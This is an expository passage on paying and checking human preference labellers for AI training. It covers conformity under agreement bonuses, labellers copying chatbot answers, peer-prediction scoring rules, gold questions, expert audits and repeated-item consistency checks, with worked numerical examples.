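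If the bonus makes people conform, the bonus group should choose the predicted favourite more often, especially on items where that favourite is wrong. To detect a fall in unpopular answers from 40% to 30%, the researcher would need about 350 independent answers per group, and more if each labeller gave several. Recording how long people spend on each item would help distinguish labellers who read the item and then conformed from those who hardly read it.

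### Seeing what other people chose

People may converge even without payment for agreement. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students factual questions and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. Only some students saw other people's estimates between rounds. The researchers paid for accuracy, so nobody earned anything by conforming.

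When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. If the same pattern appeared among labellers, an employer could easily misread it as a sign that they had learned the task.

The experiment used numerical facts, where following others is often sensible because they may know more. But a labeller who adopts someone else's taste when giving preferences no longer tells the employer about his own. Hiding peers' labels until everyone has answered, as Encord's software does, removes the most direct influence. A labeller who is told after each item whether he matched the majority still learns what the majority likes, whereas feedback on an actual error teaches him about the task.

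### Labellers who ask a chatbot

Labellers can also agree without judging for themselves by using a chatbot. If two people paste the same pair of answers into the same chatbot and copy its choice, they will usually match. Labellers who use similar models from different companies will probably also match some of the time. The employer then pays twice for roughly one model's opinion and records it as two human opinions.

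There is little evidence on how many labellers use a chatbot to choose between answers. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which found that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise a text. Using a chatbot for that task saves a lot of typing. The rate for choosing between two answers could be lower because a click takes no typing, or higher because copying is harder to spot. Chatbots have also improved a lot since 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to current use.

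In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media on 22 September, Cox (2026) reports that some contractors hired to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers have used AI to do the work. Some projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and were constantly fired for it. Another admitted using it and shared a purported termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which supplied some of the contractors, told Cox that it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. The report gives no rate of AI use.

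Copying a chatbot's answers can raise a labeller's peer score if enough other labellers copy them too. Suppose two careful labellers agree on 73% of items, a careful labeller agrees with the chatbot on 68%, and two labellers who both copy from it agree on 95%.

| Share of labellers who copy | Score of a careful labeller | Score of a labeller who copies | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | – | 73% |
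| 40% | 71% | 79% | 74% |

When 40% of labellers copy, they score eight points higher than those who do their own work. Copying starts to give the higher score once about one labeller in six does it. Yet average agreement rises by only one point, so a manager who watches that average would notice almost nothing.

If a chatbot predicts popular choices better than a typical person does, a labeller who copies its answers could score well even if nobody else copies. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority more often than people matched one another, which suggests that this can happen.

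Copying labels from a model brings the model's tendencies into data that is supposed to show what people like. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges favour flattery, which they did not find in people. Copied labels can still be good, and Huang and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT did better than people on some annotation tasks. But an employer who wants a model's choices can collect them directly, usually for less money, and record where they came from.

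Peer comparison is much better at catching another kind of misconduct that Cox describes. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies reported sometimes choosing at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst answer. Both habits soon produce a low score on clear items, whereas copying from a good chatbot produces a high one.

Reviewers therefore need evidence other than agreement to catch people who copy. An internal document that Cox obtained tells them not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Huang and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that detection software might help, but they also found that spam was easiest to spot in written answers and might go unnoticed in rating tasks. A preference label without a written reason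 has no wording or punctuation to examine, so speed is the only one of these signs left, and a labeller can disguise it by waiting before clicking.

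## Payment rules meant to make honest minority answers worthwhile

A bonus for matching a peer encourages a labeller to give the answer he expects from others. Over the past two decades, economists and computer scientists have designed other payment rules, called peer prediction, that use peers' answers in a way that lets someone with an unpopular opinion earn more by stating it than by hiding it. These rules need no answer key. They rely on a labeller's own reaction being evidence of how others reacted, even if he still expects most of them to disagree with him.

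### Scoring a forecast instead of a match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method for product reviews in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; final version 2005). In their example, half of all products are good. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A disappointed buyer should think less of the product but still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If the website pays her for matching the next review, she will say that she was satisfied.

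Under the peer-prediction rule, the website uses her review to forecast another buyer's review. It forecasts a 54% chance that the other buyer will be satisfied if she reports disappointment, and 71% if she reports satisfaction. The website then pays her according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the other buyer's actual review. The scores for a disappointed buyer are as follows.

| What she reports | Score if the other buyer is satisfied | Score if the other buyer is disappointed | Her average score |
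|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed (honest) | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Satisfied | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 | −0.75 |

She would match the other buyer more often by lying, but the lie produces an overconfident forecast, which is penalised more heavily when it is wrong. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the probabilities she believes. The website does the arithmetic, and the buyer has to trust it to do so correctly.

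Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a buyer who expects everyone else to be honest does worse by lying. The proof assumes that the website and all the buyers know and agree on the three percentages. It also assumes that different experiences lead to different forecasts, which is almost always true. An employer of labellers would have to estimate such percentages from old labels, which may already contain careless or conformist answers.

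Honesty is an equilibrium, but another one pays better. If all buyers always claim to be satisfied, each scores −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 when all are honest, and no buyer can gain by changing their answer on their own.

The website can add a constant to the scores or multiply them without changing which report pays best. It has to multiply them by enough to make forming an opinion worthwhile, which can be expensive. In the example, a buyer who tries the product and reports honestly scores only 0.024 points more on average than one who claims to be satisfied without trying it. If trying it costs her ten cents' worth of effort, each point has to be worth more than four dollars. If the website also never charges anyone for a bad score, it will pay an average of about $2.50 per review. Miller and colleagues show how to balance the budget by making raters pay one another,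 but some of them will then lose money.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the employer to know any probabilities in advance. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of what percentage of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

An answer gets a positive score if it is more common than people predicted. The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30% choose B and everyone predicted 15%, B scores ln(30/15) = 0.69. The other 70% choose A, which everyone predicted at 85%, so A scores ln(70/85) = −0.19. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

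The rule works because people who hold an opinion have reason to think it more common than other people do. In the earlier example with padding in a quarter of the items, a labeller who prefers the shorter answer should expect 53% of his peers to choose the longer one. A labeller who prefers the longer answer should expect 74%. In a large group where everyone else is honest and predicts correctly, the average scores are:

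| What the labeller prefers | Says "shorter" | Says "longer" |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Longer answer | −0.26 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of labeller earn more by being honest, whereas a matching bonus would have paid both of them to say "longer".

Prelec's proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs about how opinions vary, though the employer doesn't have to know those beliefs. The payment rule also works best with large groups. If one of three labellers chooses B and the predicted share for B is 15%, his own vote brings the actual share to 33% and he earns 0.80 for an answer that nobody else gave. If the employer leaves out his vote, B's share is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Asking for predictions on every item also takes time that labellers could spend reading.

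The rule offers no reward for honesty when everyone already knows how opinions divide. Suppose all ten labellers in the earlier example know that three of them prefer detailed answers. The predicted shares then match the actual ones, 30% for "detailed" and 70% for "brief", so both answers score zero. The three no longer lose by giving their real opinion, but they don't gain either.

### Picking the surprisingly popular answer

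An employer can also use the predictions to decide which answer to treat as correct. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. In the example where 30% answer B and the group predicted 15%, B is the surprisingly popular answer, although A has more than twice as many votes.

This could help Nora, the labeller who found errors that others missed. Suppose 20% of labellers notice an invented statistic and choose the plain answer. The rest see nothing wrong and predict that only 5% will choose it. Those who noticed the error know it is easy to miss, so they predict 25%. The average prediction is 9%, below the actual 20%, so the rule picks the plain answer. If the employer scored labellers against that answer instead of the majority's, Nora would get credit for finding the error.

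Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions with known answers, such as whether a city is a state's capital, and it made fewer mistakes than a majority vote. The projects listed on MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page concern artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts, and in most of these some people can know more than others.

The rule is harder to justify for matters of taste. If 30% of labellers prefer the detailed answer and the group predicted that 15% would, the rule selects the detailed answer as correct. But the gap only shows that people misjudged one another's tastes. It gives a developer no reason to overrule the 70% who prefer the brief answer, and scoring them against the detailed answer would penalise them for an honest preference.

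### Deducting agreement between different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) found a way to avoid asking for predictions, provided that each labeller judges several items. Their method, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, pays two labellers for agreeing on the same item and deducts the agreement between their answers to different items:

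score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

If both labellers always choose the left-hand answer, they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn 0. A labeller who flips a coin also earns 0 on average. Honest labellers who agree on 70% of items and choose left and right equally often earn 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The average payment equals the numerator of Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus agreement expected by chance.

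The deduction can make an unpopular answer worthwhile. In the earlier example, an agreement bonus led Ines and Jon to choose the polished answer on every item, even when they saw an error in it. Suppose the employer records their choices as "polished" or "plain" and applies the new rule. When Ines finds an error, there is a 42% chance that Jon found one too and will say "plain". He says "plain" on only 25% of items overall, so her honest answer earns an average of 42 − 25 = 17 points. If she says "polished" instead, she loses an average of 17 points. If both are honest, Ines says "plain" on 60% of items and Jon on 25%. They agree on 65% of shared items but only 45% of the time across different items, so each earns an average of 65 − 45 = 20 points. If both always choose the polished answer, they earn nothing.

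The three labellers who like detail also do better than under a majority score. On the items where only the amount of detail matters, each agrees with two of the nine other labellers, or 22%. If the employer records choices as "brief" or "detailed", their agreement across different items of this kind is also 22%, so they score zero. The seven who like brevity score zero too, because their agreement is 67% both on the same item and across different ones. The rule therefore stops rewarding labellers for having a common taste, but the employer can't use it to decide which taste to follow.

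In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues extended the method to questions with more than two answers. Their Correlated Agreement rule counts two answers as agreeing if they occur on the same item more often than chance would predict. Suppose labellers use four grades equally often, from "first much better" to "second much better". Each pairing of one labeller's grade with another's would occur on 6.25% of items by chance. If "first much better" and "first slightly better" occur together on 9% of items, the rule counts them as agreeing. If "first slightly better" and "second slightly better" occur together on only 5%, it counts them as disagreeing. The employer can learn from the labels which grades count as agreeing, instead of deciding in advance how far apart two grades are.

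### Agreeing on a cheap signal

Labellers can still earn money without reading if they all use the same shortcut. Zhang and colleagues use the term "cheap signal" for something that people can observe with little effort and coordinate on. Answer length is one example. Suppose the employer shuffles the positions of the answers and records each choice as "left" or "right". If everyone picks the longer answer, they agree on every shared item but only half the time across different items. They earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than twice as much as the honest labellers who earned 0.2.

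When positions are shuffled, the deduction is 50 points for everyone, so it doesn't affect a labeller's choice between reading the answers and comparing their lengths. As in the earlier example with a simple matching bonus, comparing lengths pays better once about a quarter of the peers do it.

The employer can remove the reward for this shortcut by recording choices as "longer" or "shorter". Labellers who always say "longer" then agree as often across different items as on the same item, so they earn nothing. Careful labellers who agree on 73% of items and choose the longer answer 60% of the time still earn 0.21, down from 0.23. Recording choices this way also makes honesty worthwhile for the labeller who prefers the shorter answer in the padding example.

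| How the employer records choices | Labeller honestly says "shorter" | Labeller says "longer" |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, positions shuffled | 47 − 50 = −3 points | 53 − 50 = +3 points |
| Longer or shorter | 47 − 32.5 = +14.5 points | 53 − 67.5 = −14.5 points |

But the employer has to know which shortcut labellers are using. If he corrects only for length, they can still all choose the answer with a list or the more confident tone. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that bad equilibria of this kind are unavoidable in peer prediction when people can coordinate on signals that take little effort to observe. They proposed instead paying for agreement with a trusted evaluator on a random sample of items, and found that adding peer prediction to such checks could make the incentives worse.

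### Allowing for a chatbot's answers

A chatbot's choice is another signal labellers can get with little effort, but an employer can get it too. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the employer asks a language model to label the items, groups them by the model's answer, and applies Correlated Agreement within each group. The rule then deducts agreement across different items in the same group. Two labellers who copy that model will agree about as often across those items as on the same item, so their score will be close to zero.

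The agreement rates from the earlier chatbot example show the size of the effect. If the employer uses the same chatbot, the answers he gets from it should match each copier's 95% of the time. The table assumes that each side wins equally often and that the chatbot is equally consistent on both.

| Pair of labellers | Agreement on the same item | Score without the chatbot's answers | Score allowing for them |
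|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 73% | 23 points | 16.5 points |
| One careful, one copying | 68% | 18 points | 1.8 points |
| Both copying | 95% | 45 points | 4.5 points |

If 40% of labellers copy, a careful labeller now averages about 11 points and a copier about 3. Under plain peer-agreement scoring, the copier was eight points ahead.

Zhang and colleagues prove two main results. The first requires the employer's model answers to account for almost all of the connection between a copier's answers and both the truth and other copiers' answers. Honest work then scores at least as high as any way of cheating, within a small margin, even if the cheater judges an item carefully and then combines the result with the chatbot's answer.

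The second result covers only naive strategies, in which labellers judge some items honestly and guess or copy on the rest. It requires a weaker condition, that two honest labellers still have more in common, after allowing for the employer's model answers, than two copiers do, or a copier and an honest labeller. The example above meets this condition.

To check these assumptions, the researchers had five language models each label MultiPref and a collection of 3,459 social media comments three times. The stronger assumption generally failed, because two sets of answers from the same model were still related after the researchers controlled for the third. The weaker assumption generally held if the employer and the copiers used the same model. In MultiPref, GPT-4's choices were more closely related to people's choices than two experts' choices were to each other. After the researchers controlled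 for a separate set of GPT-4 answers, the two experts' choices were more closely related.

They then replaced some of the real labellers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some guessed at random, and some gave the most common label on 90% of items and guessed on the rest. The table shows how often a real labeller outscored a cheat in one-to-one comparisons, where random scores would give 50%. The middle column shows each method's 10th percentile across trials.

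| Scoring method | Preference data, average | Preference data, worst tenth | Toxicity labels, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| Dawid-Skene | 68% | 41% | 85% |
| Correlated Agreement | 70% | 43% | 89% |
| Correlated Agreement, allowing for GPT-4's answers | 85% | 77% | 91% |

The improvement was large for preferences but small for toxicity labels. Dawid-Skene often did better when there were no copiers. Labelling half the items with the model was usually enough to beat ordinary Correlated Agreement, and sometimes a fifth was. If the employer doesn't know which chatbot people use, the researchers suggest calculating a score with each of several models and taking the lowest.

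These tests favoured the method in some ways. The main results used GPT-4 for both the copiers and the employer, and the simulated copiers never changed an answer. However, the researchers counted every original labeller as honest while acknowledging that some may have cheated, which would make all the methods look worse than they are.

An honest labeller whose answers happen to be close to the chatbot's will also score badly, because the method rewards only what labellers have in common beyond the chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could reward the wrong answers if language models become much better than people at the task. Suppose the chatbot detects an invented statistic that most labellers miss. The labellers' shared mistake then looks like human information that the chatbot lacks, and Nora, who noticed the statistic, looks as though she copied the chatbot. This problem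 is more likely with the chatbots available to labellers in 2026 than with those used in the paper's tests, which were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small models.

### Rewarding accuracy when the truth comes out later

For some tasks, the employer can check the answers after a delay. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider drivers who judge which of two AI-generated traffic reports is correct, before road sensors show whether there was congestion. Their rule uses the true answer, so it isn't peer prediction.

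Each worker reports a probability, and the platform later multiplies his influence by

1 − α × (reported probability − true outcome)²

The true outcome is 1 or 0, and α sets how quickly influence falls. A worker who believes there is a 60% chance of congestion has an average squared error of 0.24 if he reports 60% and 0.28 if he reports 80%, so exaggerating reduces his influence. Simpler rules can reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan give an example in which a report within 0.2 of the outcome gets full weight, one within 0.5 gets half, and any other gets none. The same worker expects a weight of 0.3 if he reports 60% but 0.6 if he reports 80%.

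Under this rule, workers provably gain the most influence by being honest. The platform's total error can exceed that of the single best worker, who can be identified only in hindsight, by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Quadrupling the rounds therefore halves the limit on the average excess error per round.

Hao and Duan also show that workers can manipulate Dawid-Skene-style reliability weights by joining the majority. Suppose the model initially sets each of five workers' accuracy at 60%, and four of them choose A. The model then gives the fifth an 88% chance of being right if he also chooses A, but only 23% if he chooses B. Weighting labellers by estimated reliability therefore doesn't remove the incentive to conform, though it can improve the combined answers when everyone is honest.

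Hao and Duan tested their rule on artificial data and on detecting whether a radio channel was in use. For the second test, they trained versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on reports that came from radio measurements rather than paid people. They point out that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, unlike this one, don't allow answers to be verified later.

### Trials with people

The proofs show how a perfectly calculating labeller should respond to a payment, but people may not respond that way. Miller and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Nelson and Bessler in which people learned, with training and feedback, that honesty was the best policy under a proper scoring rule. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested that method in several studies, mostly by asking people whether they recognised something. People can answer such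 questions from memory, but a preference labeller may have to read for several minutes before forming an opinion.

Zhang and colleagues used labels from real people but applied their rule only after the labelling was done, so it did not affect how the labellers worked. Their results support using the rule to detect copying, but don't show that paying by it would make labellers more honest.

Peer prediction has also influenced the training of language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) reward a model's answer according to how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. They report that this restored most of the truthfulness a model had lost through earlier malicious training. Their first proof assumes that all participants share the same starting beliefs, an assumption they call unrealistic. A second proof relaxes this for large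 and varied groups, but only guarantees that nobody can gain much by lying. The training result is weak evidence of how a labeller would respond to a bonus, because a model can adapt to a reward over many thousands of examples.

Labellers would probably struggle to learn from their pay that honesty is worthwhile. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with shuffled positions, a careful labeller with careful peers earns 0.23 per item on average, and one who picks the longer answer earns 0.10. Individual payments vary so much that a labeller would have to try each approach on about 220 items before the difference was twice its standard error. Employers would therefore have to explain the rule and convince labellers that the explanation is true.

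## Checks that do not depend on peers

Peer prediction changes what employers pay for, but it still relies on other labellers' answers, so it can penalise a labeller who avoids a mistake that most of the others make. Employers can instead use gold questions (whose answers are fixed in advance), have experts audit the labels, or ask a labeller the same question twice. They can also ask labellers who disagree to give their reasons and then answer again.

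### Gold questions

A labeller's score on gold questions is the share he gets right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for choosing these questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The right answer should be clear, because picking the "wrong" side of a close call is not evidence of carelessness. The question should also resemble the rest of the work, because a labeller who recognises a test can concentrate on that item alone.

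Their method uses a reward model to rank the unlabelled comparisons by how far its predicted preference is from 50%, and keeps the most lopsided ones, which a human expert can then check. To test whether such items are clear, the researchers compared a reward model's predictions with the recorded labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, predictions and labels matched more than 90% of the time on the tenth of items with the most lopsided predictions. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, since labellers can learn to exploit a small set.

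The trial of this idea involved 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were tests. For half the people, the tests were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other half got the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Anyone who passed both tests earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

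| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven items, passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven items, failed a test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions that state the required choice | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed did better work in both halves of the experiment, so both kinds of test seem somewhat useful. The evidence that ordinary-looking questions work better is thin, because the two gaps differ by only four points. Even if a third of the people in each half failed, that difference would have a standard error of about six points. One of the instructed questions was also flawed. Its added sentence told people to select a response that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, although the general instructions asked for the safer response. A careful person could have failed by following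 the general instructions.

Two questions are also too few to judge a labeller, since someone flipping a coin gets both right a quarter of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, fewer than 1% of coin-flippers would pass. But a labeller who guesses on one item in five, and gets every clear question right when he reads it, would still pass 96% of the time.

A test made up only of clear questions also omits the items on which labellers differ most in skill. Paul, who misses hidden errors, would get about 45 of 50 plain gold questions right, and Nora, who finds them, about 47 or 48. If ten of the 50 contained a hidden error, Paul would get 38 right and Nora 47. The employer can make such questions by inserting a false statistic into a polished answer and pairing it with a plainer, correct one. A reward model is a poor tool for finding them, because if it learned from labellers like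 Paul, it may be very confident that the polished answer is better. Unless the expert who checks the list notices the error, Nora's correct answer will then be marked wrong.

Each gold question costs as much to label as an ordinary item and usually adds nothing to the training data. This expense is modest at the 5% rate in *Reward Lightning*, but the employer also has to pay experts to write the questions, and to write new ones once labellers start sharing the answers.

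### Expert audits

In an audit, an expert labels a random sample of the items a labeller has already done, ideally without seeing his choices, and the employer counts how often the two match. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues, a team with mostly the same members as the golden-question study, worked out how much such a count can show about attention. If a labeller reads a share h of the items carefully and guesses on the rest, then

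chance of matching the expert = (1 + c × h) / 2

Here, c measures how strongly the labeller and the expert prefer the same answers. It is the average of (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) over all items, where p is the probability that the labeller would choose the first answer to an item if he read carefully, and q is the same probability for the expert. It is 1 if both always choose the same answer, and 0 if, on every item, at least one of them is equally likely to choose either answer. If their tastes are opposed, c is negative, and a careful labeller scores worse than someone who flips a coin.

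Suppose c is 0.2, roughly its value when careful people, including the expert, split 72/28 on every item. A fully attentive labeller then matches the expert 60% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items matches the expert 58% of the time. The employer would need about 6,500 audited items to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way. If the expert always picked the more popular answer, c would rise to 0.45 and the employer would need only about 1,100 items.

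The employer can rearrange the formula to estimate attention, h, from the agreement rate, A, as h = (2 × A − 1) / c. After 100 audited items, the standard error of this estimate is 49 percentage points. The employer also has to know c. A score of 58% means 80% attention if c is 0.2, but full attention if c is 0.16, so a labeller with slightly harder items can seem inattentive.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a limit that no audit can beat, even one that knows exactly how people divide on every item and can therefore give more weight to the clear ones. If n is the number of audited items, the chance of passing an inattentive labeller plus the chance of failing an attentive one is at least

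½ × exp(−n × D)

where D measures how different the labels of the two kinds of labeller look on a typical item. On three datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, it took between 100 and 500 audited items to bring this limit down to a reasonable level. On a fourth, from Skywork, it took far fewer because most of the choices were clear. For some of the datasets, the researchers had to estimate how people divide from the predictions of reward models, so the figures are only as good as those predictions.

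They conclude that auditing is impractical because a labeller who produces 1,000 labels a week would need several hundred of them checked for each weekly assessment. An employer who could afford that might as well have the experts do the labelling, and would then also need a way to assess the experts. This objection is fair for weekly audits meant to detect small lapses in attention, but an employer can instead combine results over several months or audit mostly clear items. On items where careful people and the expert split 95/5, checking about 190 would be enough to distinguish the two labellers in the example.

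The calculation also leaves out an expert's main advantage. In the model, a labeller either reads and reports a typical preference or guesses, so all attentive labellers are equally accurate. An expert with enough time can discover that Nora was right about the invented statistic. That takes judgement as well as counting, and recognising good judgement may require quite a different number of items from measuring attention.

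The result of an expert audit also depends on whether the expert sees the worker's answer first. *Safe RLHF* accepted a batch if its checks reached 90% agreement, although its crowdworkers agreed with one another on only 69% of helpfulness choices. If the workers were attentive, an expert who labelled such items without seeing the workers' choices would match a given worker on at most 81% of them, even by always choosing the popular answer. The researchers may therefore have looked at each worker's choice and judged whether it was acceptable. This is faster than labelling blind and fairer on matters of taste, but a reviewer who has already seen an answer can easily find a reason to approve it.

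### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the expert with the labeller himself. The employer picks some of the labeller's items at random, shows them to him again later, and counts how often he makes the same choice. The formula is similar:

chance of repeating a choice = (1 + (1 − d) × h) / 2

The new term, d, measures how unstable a labeller's choices are when he is careful. At d = 0, a careful labeller always repeats his choice, and at d = 1 he repeats it half the time. If d is 0.1, a careful labeller repeats 95% of his choices, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items repeats 86%. This nine-point gap compares with two points for the expert audit. The employer needs only about 110 repeated items to tell the two labellers apart with the same 5% error rates.

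Repeats work better here because they remove differences between people. A labeller with unusual taste may disagree with the expert on most items but should still agree with himself. The researchers prove that repeats are more informative than audits whenever 1 − d exceeds c, and they expect this to be the usual case because a careful person's preferences should be stable. In their main simulations, they set d at 0.02, so a careful labeller gives the same answer on a repeat 99% of the time.

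That looks optimistic. In the small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. Even if they had all been fully attentive, d would be 0.64. A labeller who guessed on a fifth of the items would then repeat 64% of his choices instead of 68%, and detecting him would take about 1,900 repeated items. Repeats would still beat the expert audit with c at 0.2, but not an audit of items that split people 95/5.

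The model also assumes that d is the same for every item, although people are less likely to repeat their answer when the choice is close. The employer should therefore give every labeller the same repeated items, so that nobody seems inconsistent just because they got more close calls.

Ghafouri and colleagues found further evidence of instability in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models. They looked for people who had rated an identical answer to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message. A third gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model.

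A consistency score doesn't distinguish between these cases, though they probably have different causes. The first labeller may have had no real opinion about a greeting, the second may not have read the reply the first time, and the third could reasonably have seen the same answer as balanced one day and evasive another. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by cause and attributed 25 to no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, and four to confusion or inattention. They had to infer the causes from the texts and scores, and they had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common such lapses are. But the counts do suggest that an employer should repeat items on which a careful person would have a settled view.

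### What repeats cost and whom they miss

Repeating items adds little to the cost of labelling. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five labellers each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents a label, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 and gives each labeller 100 repeats, close to the 110 in the earlier calculation. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough for a reliable estimate, but with 20, the standard error for a labeller who makes the same choice on 86% of repeats is almost eight points. They also advise leaving at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably using separate sessions, so that labellers don't remember what they chose.

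The two answers should be shown in the opposite order the second time. The next table shows how often different labellers repeat a choice when d is 0.1.

| Labeller | Same order both times | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 95% | 95% |
| Guesses on one item in five | 86% | 86% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left-hand answer | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% |

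Repeating a question with the two answers swapped exposes a labeller who always clicks on the left, but no number of repeats will expose one who always picks the longer answer. He scores higher on consistency than a careful labeller who sometimes changes her mind. A labeller who overlooks the same invented statistic both times isn't marked down either. The employer can catch the longer-answer rule with gold questions, whose correct answers are already known, if the shorter answer is clearly better.

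A labeller who gives stable answers to exact repeats can still answer differently when a question is reworded. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness, Ghafouri and colleagues found two prompts asking how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power levels while bypassing its safety systems. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Across three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Equivalence is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the differences may be deliberate.

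### Tying pay to a check

Basing pay on a noisy check is risky. Suppose a labeller needs two dollars' worth of extra effort to raise his attention from 80% to 100%. With the values used above, his agreement with the expert would rise by two points and his agreement with himself by nine. To make the effort worthwhile, the employer must pay at least a dollar per point of agreement with the expert, but only about 22 cents per point of self-agreement. If each score comes from 100 items, luck will typically move a careful labeller's pay by about five dollars when pay is based on agreement with the expert, and by about 50 cents when it is based on self-agreement.

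A labeller who cares only about his average pay won't mind the luck, and the employer can then get the ideal result from even a very small check. Most people dislike such risk, though, and want extra money to accept it. Liu and colleagues measure the resulting loss as the difference between what the employer gains from the work and what he would gain if he could observe attention directly. They compare two kinds of contract:

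- A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone whose score reaches a pass mark. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1 / √(n log n), where n is the number of checked items.
- A linear contract pays in proportion to the score. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1 / n, and the researchers prove that no other contract can make it shrink at a faster rate.

Checking 400 items instead of 100 cuts the loss to 44% of its earlier size under the binary contract and to 25% under the linear one. The binary contract improves more slowly because, as the check becomes more accurate, the labeller can reduce his attention until he is only just above the pass mark. He therefore always runs some risk of missing the bonus through bad luck. In an earlier analysis, Frick and colleagues found that binary contracts do best, but they assumed that people choose from a few fixed levels of effort.

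A better check also reduces the loss. With c at 0.2, d at 0.1 and a target of about 94% attention, one repeated item gives the employer as much information about attention as about 70 audited items. In the simulations, repeated items had the largest advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many comparisons are close, and a smaller advantage on datasets with clearer comparisons.

Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that the pass mark in a binary contract lets the employer keep attention within a chosen distance of the target, whereas a linear contract gives no such guarantee. The binary contract is also easier to explain to labellers.

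These results come from proofs and simulations, and the model lets labellers only read each item carefully or guess. Real labellers could also follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer. Under a linear contract based on self-consistency, that rule earns the maximum payment for almost no effort. An employer who pays for consistency alone may therefore get fewer random choices but more mechanical ones. The Prolific experiment doesn't settle whether bonuses make people more careful, because everyone in it could earn one.

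### Whose views a consistency filter keeps

Removing inconsistent labellers can change the overall verdict on harm, as it did for 18.6% of prompts when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered the PluriHarms labellers. It may seem fairer than removing people who disagree with the majority, since it compares each person only with themselves.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the filter could not use repeated questions. Instead, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods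 varies more within the theme than someone who gives both 90, even though the first person is drawing a sensible distinction.

To test the effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above the middle of the scale. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the labellers changed the verdict on 17 prompts, compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% fits the sum of these two counts if there were 150 prompts in all. In that case, keeping only the more consistent half would have changed about 11% of the verdicts.

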